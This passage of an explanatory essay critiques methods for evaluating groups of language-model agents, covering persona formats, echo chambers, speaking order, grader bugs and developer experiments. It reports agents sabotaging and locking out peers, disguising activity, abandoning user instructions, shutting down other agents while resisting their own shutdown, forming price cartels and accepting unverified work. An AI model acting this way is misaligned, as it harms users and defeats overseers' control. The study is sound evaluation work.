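The three personas don't have exactly the same content. The prose ends with a passing mention of staying competitive, whereas the list and the table both give "Stay strategic and competitive" a line of its own. That extra emphasis could explain why Gemini cooperated equally little when given the list or the table, but not why GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of rounds when given the table. The table significantly lowered DeepSeek's cooperation, but the list had little apparent effect, so an evaluator who tried only the list would miss the change.

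The team also kept the prose persona and reworded the rules of the game. Calling the two actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard labels. The new labels made little difference to Claude and DeepSeek. Gemini cooperated 9 points less, but the drop was not statistically significant.

These figures also happen to suggest that two ordinary descriptions of the same game can produce cooperation rates at least 17 percentage points apart. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in at most 80.7% of rounds under the standard labels. With the same prose persona, it cooperated in 98.2% of rounds in the persona experiment, probably because that experiment worded the rules slightly differently.

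The format of the agents' memory mattered much less. Ye and colleagues showed agents the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. For Gemini it was 13.8 points but not significant, so an effect remains possible. They tested memory formats only with the prose persona, so the format might matter more with the list.

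### Scripted opponents and copies

In a separate part of the May experiment, Ye and colleagues had each model play against four scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied the model's previous move. Against all four, GPT-5.2 was least cooperative when given the table persona. Against the opponent that always cooperated, it earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest gap possible. The model must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the prose.

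But two GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona cooperated almost all the time. Cooperation collapsed in pairs of copies with the list persona, yet an evaluator who screened personas against scripted opponents would worry most about the table persona.

In October, Ye and colleagues compared play against scripted opponents with play between copies of the same model. For GPT-5.2, replacing the prose with the list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripted opponents and by 75 points between copies. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but for DeepSeek it shrank from 10 points to 1. When the table replaced the prose, the effect for GPT-5.2 shrank from 59 points against scripts to 1 between copies. Interaction between agents can therefore make a large difference nearly disappear, although the "butterfly effect" in the paper's title suggests that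 small differences grow.

Interaction may not be the only cause. The prompts described the opponent as following a fixed policy in one setting and as a model with the same prompt framing in the other. An agent that believes it faces a near-copy of itself already has a reason to cooperate before play begins. Giving agents the same description of their opponent in both settings would separate the two explanations.

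Both agents in a pair also had the same model and persona. The experiment therefore shows that models differ, but not how different models behave when paired with each other. A test of mixed groups would pair GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek, or a prose agent with a list agent, and record each agent's choices separately. Two versions of an agent require only three pairings, or four if the two agents in a pair have different roles.

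### An echo chamber of 100 agents

In the second, less constrained experiment that Ye and colleagues reported in May, a hundred agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each had a short biography and a fixed opinion on a five-point scale. In each of 15 rounds, an agent had a 30% chance of becoming active. Active agents saw up to five recent posts from their neighbours in a fixed network, then posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent. Because opinions never changed, the experiment could show who interacted with whom but not whether agents became more extreme.

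The first outcome was the share of reposts and replies that stayed within an opinion group (against, neutral or for). The second, *assortativity*, compares that share with the share expected if agents ignored one another's opinions:

(observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share).

It is 0 if opinions make no difference and 1 if agents interact only with their own group. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

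| Change | Assortativity | Same-group share |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours more alike in opinion (low, medium, high) | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 0.462, 0.542, 0.538 |
| Which opinion group held the best-connected positions | No significant difference | 0.690 to 0.759 |
| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | 0.247 to 0.277 | 0.542 to 0.568 |
| 50% chance of being active instead of 30% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
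| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Ye and colleagues retested the last three changes in October and got different results for GPT-5.2 on two of them. A higher chance of being active, which had made no significant difference before, now raised assortativity by 0.068, and the larger feed no longer made a significant difference. The October paper used a different statistical test, but that can't explain the change in results, because the estimated effect of the feed also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001. A longer memory still made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, but it raised assortativity by 0.063 to 0.092 in the other three models. A null result from one model is therefore not a good reason to stop checking a setting.

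The October paper also compared personas written as a list with personas written as prose. Prose lowered GPT-5.2's assortativity by 0.194. This exceeds the 0.145 difference between the least and most like-minded networks in May, so the format of the personas mattered at least as much as the social structure the simulation was meant to study. Assortativity in the other three models changed by 0.035 or less.

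GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but the same target in only 55.1%. The 55.1% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the format, because it counts decisions without a target as disagreements and because some targets would change even in a rerun with identical personas.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. A *representation* change presents the same set-up differently, such as by turning prose into a list, reordering instructions or renaming Agent A as Alice. A *design* change alters the simulated system, such as its network, its number of agents or who can speak to whom. If reformatting a persona reverses a result about cooperation, the result isn't good evidence about cooperation in general, but if a different network reverses it, the evaluator may have learned when cooperation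 occurs.

Some changes don't fit this neatly. For example, describing a dilemma in moral terms changes only the wording, but people respond to such wording too. Ye and colleagues therefore also ask whether each change is *context-relevant*, meaning that it matches a meaningful condition in the situation the claim is about. The answer can be debatable. For example, they classify feed size as irrelevant to echo chambers, although how much users see is one of the main things a social media platform controls.

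Their *Social Simulation Audit Card* turns this into a procedure. The evaluator first states the claim and what must remain true for the claim to hold, then lists the changes to test and says which are relevant. Before seeing any results, the evaluator records the alternatives, models, number of runs and criterion for success. After the tests, the evaluator reports the size and uncertainty of every effect and chooses one of four verdicts.

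In the pricing test, the claim might be that hiding rivals' prices lowers the collusion index by at least 0.10. These invented results would lead to each verdict:

| Result of the audit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Clear drops of 0.20 to 0.28 with every prompt format and with three, four or five sellers | Robust |
| A drop of 0.25 with three or four sellers, but none with five | Scope-limited |
| A drop of 0.25 with a prose prompt, but a rise with a list | Implementation-sensitive |
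| An average drop of 0.12, with a margin of error of 0.15 | Inconclusive |

For their own experiments, Ye and colleagues judged the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive, and a drop of 76 points easily justifies that verdict. Their verdict on the echo chamber is less secure. In May they called its presence scope-limited because the same-group share was above 0.5 only in the more like-minded networks. But with three opinion groups, solving the assortativity formula for the share expected by chance gives about 0.35 to 0.39, so even the least like-minded network had more same-group interaction than chance would produce. In October they called the claim inconclusive because they had not specified what would count as an echo chamber. The card includes that criterion, to be specified in advance, to prevent this kind of uncertainty.

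The card covers the simulation but leaves scoring to a later stage. An evaluator should audit scoring too, because a different judge model or keyword list can also reverse a conclusion.

### Speaking order and team structure

In many systems, agents work in sequence and read what earlier agents wrote. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested whether the order of the agents affects loan decisions. (*Topology* is the pattern of who can observe or message whom, including the order in which agents act.) Four copies of a model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and all earlier opinions, and the last agent made the decision. The team used the same 5,760 invented applications for every order.

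| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

If the decisions are independent, random variation in each approval rate should be well under one point with so many applications, so chance can't explain these ranges. The ranges in the paper's main text, including 14 points for a 70B model, are smaller than those in its appendix, but even a 14-point difference would change the outcome for hundreds of applicants.

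Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on topology, not on model scale or alignment. Their data support an effect of topology, but scale matters too. The range was almost two-thirds smaller for the 70B model than for the 3B model of the same family, which contradicts their statement that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale. They didn't vary alignment, so their experiment can't show whether it matters more or less than topology.

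They attribute the effect of order mainly to the first speaker. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first. But changing the order also changes who speaks last and makes the decision. Each role comes last in six of the 24 orders, so comparing orders with the same final role would help separate the influence of the first opinion from the final speaker's power to decide.

Agents using the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of earlier errors, compared with about 90% and 20% for agents using the small model. Bajaj and colleagues take this as a sign that agents using larger models defer to the first speaker. Some deference must have occurred, because speaking order mattered. But copies of a capable model may also agree because they would reach the same decision alone. Measuring deference therefore requires solo decisions from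 each role, like the solo versions that Fadel and colleagues used.

The study also tested a parallel structure, in which the four roles gave independent opinions to a fifth agent that made the decision. This removed the effect of speaking order, but the 3B model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. The 70B model approved 81.7% and still distinguished between applicants, with approval rates ranging from about 75% for low scores to 90% for high ones. Compared with the average sequential team, the parallel structure raised approvals by 16.9 points for the small model and lowered them by 1.4 points for the large one. Testing only the small model could therefore have led to the false conclusion that parallel teams generally approve more loans.

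### Language

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a safety instruction can have opposite effects in different languages. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by treatment.) The study simulated ten agents in a residential facility where pressure to accept sexual coercion and punish resisters grew over 15 turns. Some of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui calls this instruction "alignment", although it was in the prompt and involved no training.

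In the first study, of 150 runs, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered a "collective pathology" index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. The index added the standardised rates of sexual words and marks of private thought, such as text in parentheses or between asterisks, then subtracted the rate of protective words. A program counted all three. Fukui had not predicted the reversal, and the evidence for the Japanese increase was modest (p = 0.038).

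A second study, of 1,174 runs in 16 languages, found that the index was lower with the instruction in eight languages and higher in the other eight. Fukui grouped the languages by the direction of this change, then tested whether the groups responded differently. They did, but the average rise in the group with higher indices was not significant. This is reasonable evidence that the instruction lowered the index in some languages and not in others, but weak evidence that it generally raised the index in half of them.

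The difference between the groups also came almost entirely from the marks of private thought. The groups did not differ significantly in how the instruction changed sexual or protective words. Models may use parentheses and asterisks differently in different languages. If so, the index would count a difference in writing style as a difference in pathology.

The instruction was always in English, even for agents that spoke one of the other 15 languages. Repeating the test with a translated instruction would show whether this mismatch affected the results. A further study found the improvement in English in all three model families it tested, but Fukui describes the Japanese reversal as specific to the model. It is safest not to assume that a safety prompt tested in English will work equally well in other languages.

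A second index, for "dissociation", rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But protective words raise this index, and the agents were instructed to protect others, so the increase may only mean that they followed the instruction.

### Testing combinations

Ye and colleagues mostly changed one factor at a time from a fixed starting point. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination of the chosen settings (a *factorial design*), but it can't show whether the effect of one factor depends on another (an *interaction*).

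Suppose the evaluator of the pricing test varies both the visibility of rivals' prices and the format of the prompt. The cells give the average collusion index, using the earlier results for the prose prompt and invented ones for the list:

| Prompt format | Prices visible | Prices hidden | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| List | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

Hiding prices helps consumers if the prompt is prose but harms them if it is a list. It lowers the index from 0.50 to 0.25 with a prose prompt and raises it from 0.20 to 0.40 with a list. Switching from prose to a list and hiding prices together is therefore worse for consumers than doing either alone. An evaluator who tested one change at a time would expect the combination to help, because each change on its own lowers the index from 0.50. Adding the two effects would predict an index of 0.50 − 0.25 −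 0.30 = −0.05, slightly below the competitive level.

Averaging the two rows is also misleading, because visibility matters in both but the average effect of hiding is only −0.025.

Factorial designs also use runs efficiently. With 32 runs and three factors that each have two settings, changing one factor at a time gives four configurations of eight runs, so each comparison is eight runs against eight. A factorial design gives eight configurations of four runs, and every run contributes to every average effect, so each comparison is 16 runs against 16, which halves the variance of each estimated average effect. Interactions are harder to measure. In a two-by-two design, the difference between the two effects of hiding has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

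#### A large factorial experiment

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, used a full factorial design to test single agents. A coding agent had to complete four scientific tasks, such as predicting the folded structure of RNA, with access to specialist models made for that work. The team varied five factors:

- information about the specialist model, from none to a full recipe
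- whether the agent reasoned in writing, and whether it kept that reasoning for later steps
- how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer
- a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the underlying model, from a choice of three Qwen3.5 models.

These factors have 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. With five repeats on each of four tasks, the main experiment took 8,640 runs.

In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some of the five repeats but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that a reliable comparison of configurations takes about five runs of each. That is a minimum for their tasks, and groups of agents may need more.

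Information had the largest effect, ahead of time and model size. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Some factors interacted strongly enough to reverse an effect. Testing time limits only with poorly informed agents would have suggested that time doesn't matter. Asking agents to check their answers barely changed how they checked them, but giving them a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially.

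These rankings depend on the settings the team chose. Information might not have outranked model size if the smallest model had been much weaker. Scores also need to be read alongside completion rates, because the team scored only the runs that finished, and a configuration that finishes only when things go well can look better than it is.

Their results still support the title's claim. On the astronomy questions, the underlying model scored 96.7% on its own, but agents with access to a weaker specialist model averaged only 68.5% when they finished, so the model's own score would have been a poor guide to how the agents performed.

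### When the full grid is too expensive

Ye and colleagues list 13 kinds of choice that an audit could vary, eight about design and five about representation. With only two settings for each, a full grid has 2¹³ = 8,192 configurations, or almost 246,000 runs at 30 runs each. Varying the speaking order makes the full grid even larger, because four agents can speak in 24 possible orders and eight can speak in 40,320.

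They suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim. For a claim about strategic cooperation, they would check the persona and the game description before the memory format. They also recommend trying several alternatives for each choice instead of two, and testing more than one model family before making claims about language-model agents in general. For example, a test of DeepSeek alone with only the prose and the list would have missed almost all of the problem.

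A *fractional factorial* design runs a balanced subset of the grid. Sixteen configurations are enough to estimate the average effects of the 13 two-setting choices if interactions between the choices are negligible. Otherwise, an apparent effect of one choice may come from an interaction between others.

In the pricing example, suppose the evaluator adds a third factor, whether sellers are identified by letters or human names, and that this choice has no effect. A half-sized design could use letters for the two configurations that scored 0.25 and 0.20, and human names for the two that scored 0.50 and 0.40. The averages are then 0.225 with letters and 0.45 with human names, so human names seem to double the index, but the whole difference comes from the interaction between visibility and prompt format.

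A fractional design is therefore most useful for screening factors to find the few that seem to matter. The evaluator can then test every combination of those few in new runs. For details that shouldn't matter, such as names and speaking order, the evaluator can instead choose values at random for each run. The result then applies to a range of details rather than one arbitrary choice, although the effect of each detail is harder to see.

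#### Specification curves

Researchers can make results from many configurations easier to read with a *specification curve*, which social scientists developed for studies whose conclusions depend on choices made during analysis. Ye and colleagues mention it alongside *multiverse analysis*, a similar method, as an example of how other fields handle sensitivity. It has four steps:

1. List every reasonable combination of choices before looking at the results.
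2. Estimate the effect separately for each combination.
3. Plot the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark underneath which choices produced each one.
4. Test whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance, for example with a permutation test.

In the pricing test, combining two prompt formats, two naming styles and two speaking orders gives eight estimates of the effect of hiding prices. Sorted, they might be −0.29, −0.27, −0.25, −0.22, +0.15, +0.18, +0.20 and +0.24. If all four negative estimates come from the prose prompt and all four positive ones from the list prompt, the marks under the estimates show that the prompt format causes the change in sign.

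A social scientist can usually calculate the whole curve from one dataset. Someone evaluating agents can apply a new scoring rule to old transcripts, but needs new runs for each new prompt or network. With few runs per configuration, some of the spread in the curve will be noise, and sorting the results makes that noise look like a smooth trend.

The share of estimates that support a claim depends on which combinations the researcher listed, so it isn't the probability that the claim is true. For example, adding five more variants of the prose prompt would make hiding prices look more reliably beneficial. Ratings have the same problem when someone enters duplicate agents.

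### Objections to robustness audits

Ye and colleagues agree that every empirical method is sensitive to something, as surveys are to question wording and older simulations are to starting conditions. They answer this objection by noting that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with sensitivity, such as sensitivity analyses, and that language-model simulations need their own. They also argue that text gives researchers far more choices than a few numerical settings would, and that the effects of those choices are harder to predict. Their results support this, since few people would have guessed that GPT-5.2 would respond so differently to a list and a table.

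Cost is a more serious objection. A small laboratory can't test thousands of configurations, and requiring it would leave research on large groups of agents to rich companies. Ye and colleagues propose matching the audit to the claim. An exploratory study needs only enough checks to show that its finding isn't peculiar to one prompt, seed or model. A claim about *why* something happens needs more checks, and a simulation meant to guide policy needs the most. They also ask researchers to report which choices they didn't test, so that others can test them. This is a reasonable compromise, and even a small audit can be informative. For example, two extra persona formats with 30 runs each would have been enough to overturn a claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably.

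A third objection is that sensitivity to format is a real finding if the purpose is to learn how AI agents behave. A company that writes its agents' instructions as a list may get agents that defect. Ye and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a flaw because they want to learn about human societies, where people don't behave differently because a description of them is formatted differently. A robustness audit can't establish whether simulated agents resemble people at all.

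This changes what the evaluator should conclude, but the audit is still necessary. Without it, the evaluator would have reported a cooperation rate of either 98% or 23% for GPT-5.2 agents, with no reason to suspect that the other figure was possible. The audit lets the evaluator report both figures and advise developers to test the exact prompt they plan to use. A single average would depend on how often developers use each format, and almost no pair would cooperate at that rate.

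## Developers' experiments with groups of agents

AI developers also test their models in groups, often on longer and messier tasks than a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a varied set of such experiments with the company's Claude models. The amount of evidence differs greatly between them:

| Experiment | Agents per group | Runs |
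|---|---|---|
| Searching for software vulnerabilities | 45 | Not stated |
| Building a computer game | 10 to 80 | Not stated; results averaged over three prompts |
| Pooling scattered facts | 4 | 400 per model |
| Conflicting instructions | 3 | 120 per model |
| Setting prices | 3 to 8 | Not stated |

Some of the most striking observations each come from a single run. In one such run, agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. A single run is enough to show that such a jam can happen, but not to estimate how often.

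### A swarm against independent agents

In the vulnerability search, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same prompt. The agents had to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which submissions were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. These are the results for Claude Mythos Preview (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes):

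| | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found only three times as many per token. About half of its findings were outside the core directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

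That judgement is uncertain. Dividing the swarm's roughly 133 core findings by all 27 million tokens gives 4.9 per million, against 3.2 for the independent agents. Chance could explain this gap, because the independent agents' count of 21 is compatible with a true rate of about 2.0 to 4.9 per million, even if each finding was independent of the others. But the calculation also understates the swarm's yield in the core directories, because the swarm used some of its tokens searching elsewhere. If it used half of them elsewhere, that yield was close to 10 per million. Anthropic doesn't report the split, so the experiment can't show which method is more efficient.

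Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because they found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. Those 12 are a small share of the swarm's 266 findings but more than half of the independent agents' 21. Adding the independent agents' results to the swarm's would have raised the total only to 275.

### Equal budget, scope and information

A fair comparison gives the group and the single agents the same total budget, scope and information, and scores both the same way. The budget should cover every agent, including reviewers, and the single-agent side should be able to use all of it, for example by pooling several independent attempts. Anthropic could have measured what *coordination* adds by giving another 45 agents the same prompt and token budget but no forum, then removing duplicate findings.

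Users may care more about money or time than tokens, and the choice of measure can change whether a single agent or a group performs better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes an experiment that handles this choice well. Agents had to rebuild 166 programs without seeing the source code, and hidden tests checked whether each copy behaved like the original. Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of five equals and with a lead agent that could create helpers.

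The system card plots the average score against both tokens and time, so readers can compare the three arrangements at the same token or time budget. The five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent needed, but used more tokens. The lead agent with helpers saved less time but had the highest final score. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts and fixed processing speeds, plus the measured running time of the tools, so the load on the model servers didn't affect the comparison.

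The comparison is still not perfectly equal. Each agent in a group had its own limit of a million tokens, so a group could keep using tokens after a single agent would have had to stop. The helpers saw only the lead agent's instructions, whereas every member of the five-agent team saw the full task. In 72% of runs, safety filters caused a different model, Opus 5, to complete at least one turn, although this affected under 1% of all turns. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores only to compare the arrangements with one another.

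### Whether merged code measures coordination

Hidden tests measure the quality of a group's work. Anthropic used two less direct measures in an experiment that used five different Claude models, where it asked groups of up to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. One measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that the agents merged into the main version. The other was code sharing, which is based on how much of each file other agents wrote.

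Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Anthropic calculates the agent's code-sharing score by averaging the other agents' shares of the files, weighting each file by the agent's own share of it. The score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that mostly makes small changes to other agents' files scores close to 1.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but each agent worked mostly on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, which Anthropic treats as the best coordination.

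A low merge rate is a reasonable sign of trouble, since abandoned changes are wasted work. A high rate is harder to interpret, because agents can achieve one by merging bad code without reviewing it. Code sharing is an even weaker measure of coordination. Good programmers often divide a project so that each person works on a separate part, which lowers the score, and two agents that keep undoing each other's edits may raise it.

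The finished games can't validate merge rate or code sharing as measures, because every model's games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, were hard to learn and had confusing interfaces. A better check would be to give groups a project with hidden tests of whether the parts work together, then see whether groups with high merge rates and code sharing pass more of those tests.

### Scattered facts and an unreliable source

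Anthropic measured another kind of coordination by dividing information among agents. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. Facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. After a discussion, each agent voted.

In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. This baseline breaks the rule of equal information on purpose, to show how well a model can do when it doesn't have to get facts from other agents. Since the models could solve the problem when they had all the facts, the groups must have failed to share the private facts or to give them enough weight.

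A majority of four requires three votes, so agents voting independently at random would give the better option a majority 5/16 of the time, or 31%. Most models were close to or below that level. With 400 episodes per model, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points if the episodes are independent, but wider if they reuse the same scenarios. Having the agents also vote before the discussion would show whether talking helped. Counting how many private facts they mentioned would show whether they failed to share the facts or shared them and weren't believed.

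Another experiment tested whether agents could recognise a liar. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. Anthropic compared each model with one policy that trusted every source and another that ignored the liar once two other sources had contradicted it. As lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing a route stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

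Good results on both tests are better evidence of judgement than a good result on only one. An agent that distrusts everyone might resist the liar, but it would also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact.

### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in deployment. Three copies of a model shared a server, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents interfered with one another's work, and some locked others out or disguised their own activity. Sabotage occurred with every model tested.

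Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force, passivity, truce and not settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were not settled. If the 120 runs per model are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is roughly 94% to just under 100%, so chance can't explain the difference. But all the runs repeat one scenario, a dispute over a program, so they give little information about disputes over, say, money.

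The label "truce" also describes only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. A set of runs with a 98% truce rate can therefore still include a good deal of sabotage.

A truce also does not mean that the agents served their users well. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. A commentary on the experiments makes the same objection in its title, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). In many of the successful episodes, agents asked a human to decide, which seems a much better outcome and deserves its own category.

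An accident described in Anthropic's June *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the truce rate could be very different in another situation. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems when a fault in the harness made some of them share files and usage limits. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping them. This was a single incident, but it suggests that the truce rate may depend on how easily agents can discover one another, since they can't negotiate with peers they haven't recognised.

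### Who assigns the outcome

Anthropic defines the four outcomes but doesn't say whether people or a language model assigned them. Some cases could fit two categories. If two agents stop work and leave the third to finish, this might be passivity or an agreed truce. An evaluator can reduce the ambiguity by recording facts about the server, such as which agents still have access, separately from what the agents wrote.

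Two people should also label a sample of runs independently. They can agree often by chance, so the share of matching labels isn't enough to show that the labels are reliable. If each person labels a random 90% of runs "truce", they will agree on whether a run was a truce 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

Automatic graders also need to be checked. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined the grader of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a single agent serves simulated customers. To score an agent, the grader applied the correct solution to the agent's database and compared the result with the agent's, but it then left the correct solution in place. This fault did not affect the benchmark's own first score. However, Chen's harness graded each session again after it ended, and this second grading compared the correct solution with itself.

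Correcting the error across 4,320 episodes lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the agent, and a different agent ranked first after the correction.

Junjie Chen proposes testing a grader on cases with known answers. An agent that does nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of the right answer must pass. Other checks confirm that grading doesn't change the data and that its order doesn't matter. To test these checks, Chen inserted defects into three versions of a grader. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of defect and grader that behaved detectably differently from the original, and raised no alarm on the working version. They missed a defect that hid the grader's errors, and no check caught overly lenient matching of numbers. Chen designed the defects, so the detection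 rate may be lower for faults that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic applied a similar check in its program-rebuilding test when it dropped 34 tasks on which the original program scored below 0.9. For the conflict experiment, an evaluator could give the grader transcripts in which the agents fight to the end, all three sign an agreement, or two declare peace after locking out the third. The grader should label only the three-way agreement a truce, no matter how the agents word their messages.

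### Price matching and collusion

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought stock at the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. Anthropic describes both behaviours as collusion.

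The written agreements are good evidence of an attempt to collude, but matching prices alone are not. If the products are identical and customers buy from the cheapest seller, competition should push every price down to about 10. Sellers who all charge 10.01 have matching prices but are still competing as hard as they can. If they all charge 15, competition doesn't explain the price. When the products differ, sellers can charge more than the wholesale price without colluding. In the pricing test, for example, the competitive price was 1.33 and the unit cost was 1.00.

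Anthropic publishes no benchmark price for its game, so readers can't classify the price matching. An index like the one in the pricing test, running from the competitive price to the monopoly price, would show how high the matched prices were. Running the game for a single round would also help. If sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation, they should lower them when there are no later rounds.

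Agreements and prices are separate pieces of evidence, and an evaluator needs both:

| | Prices near the competitive level | Prices well above it |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Ordinary competition | Tacit collusion, or sellers that price badly |
| Agreement | Failed cartel | Working cartel |

An apparent arrangement between agents may not depend on the incentive that started it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents verify each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured acceptance. Some of the pairs that began accepting unverified work continued after learning that the reward had stopped. A penalty had no significant effect, but erasing the agents' memory ended the behaviour every time. The agents seem to have been following precedent more than calculating advantage, so a "collusion" score may partly measure what is in their memory.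 When Cahyono made proper verification possible again, the agents rejected faulty work as reliably as fresh agents did.

### Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs tests models from competing developers against one another. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade or cooperate, but each has its own score.

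Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) names the opponents and states the number of runs, which makes the results easier to judge:

| Model | Average alone (6 runs) | Average in the Arena (4 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games a third of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it is the best. Its large lead in the separate solo runs makes its first place more believable. The order of the other two is uncertain, because they swap places between the columns and finished only $164 apart in the Arena. Results on this kind of task can vary a great deal. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model in the original single-agent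 test had some runs that went badly wrong. More games would help, but even a solo run costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5.

#### Cartels

Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none of four. If a cartel were equally likely in both sets of games, the probability of this split would be 1/210. But the opponents also changed. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 had played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Still, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which suggests that the model itself has changed. Running Opus 5 against the new opponents would test this directly.

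Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This comparison is less secure than it sounds, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs accounted for this by comparing the share of emails about coordination, which was still more than twice as high for Fable 5.

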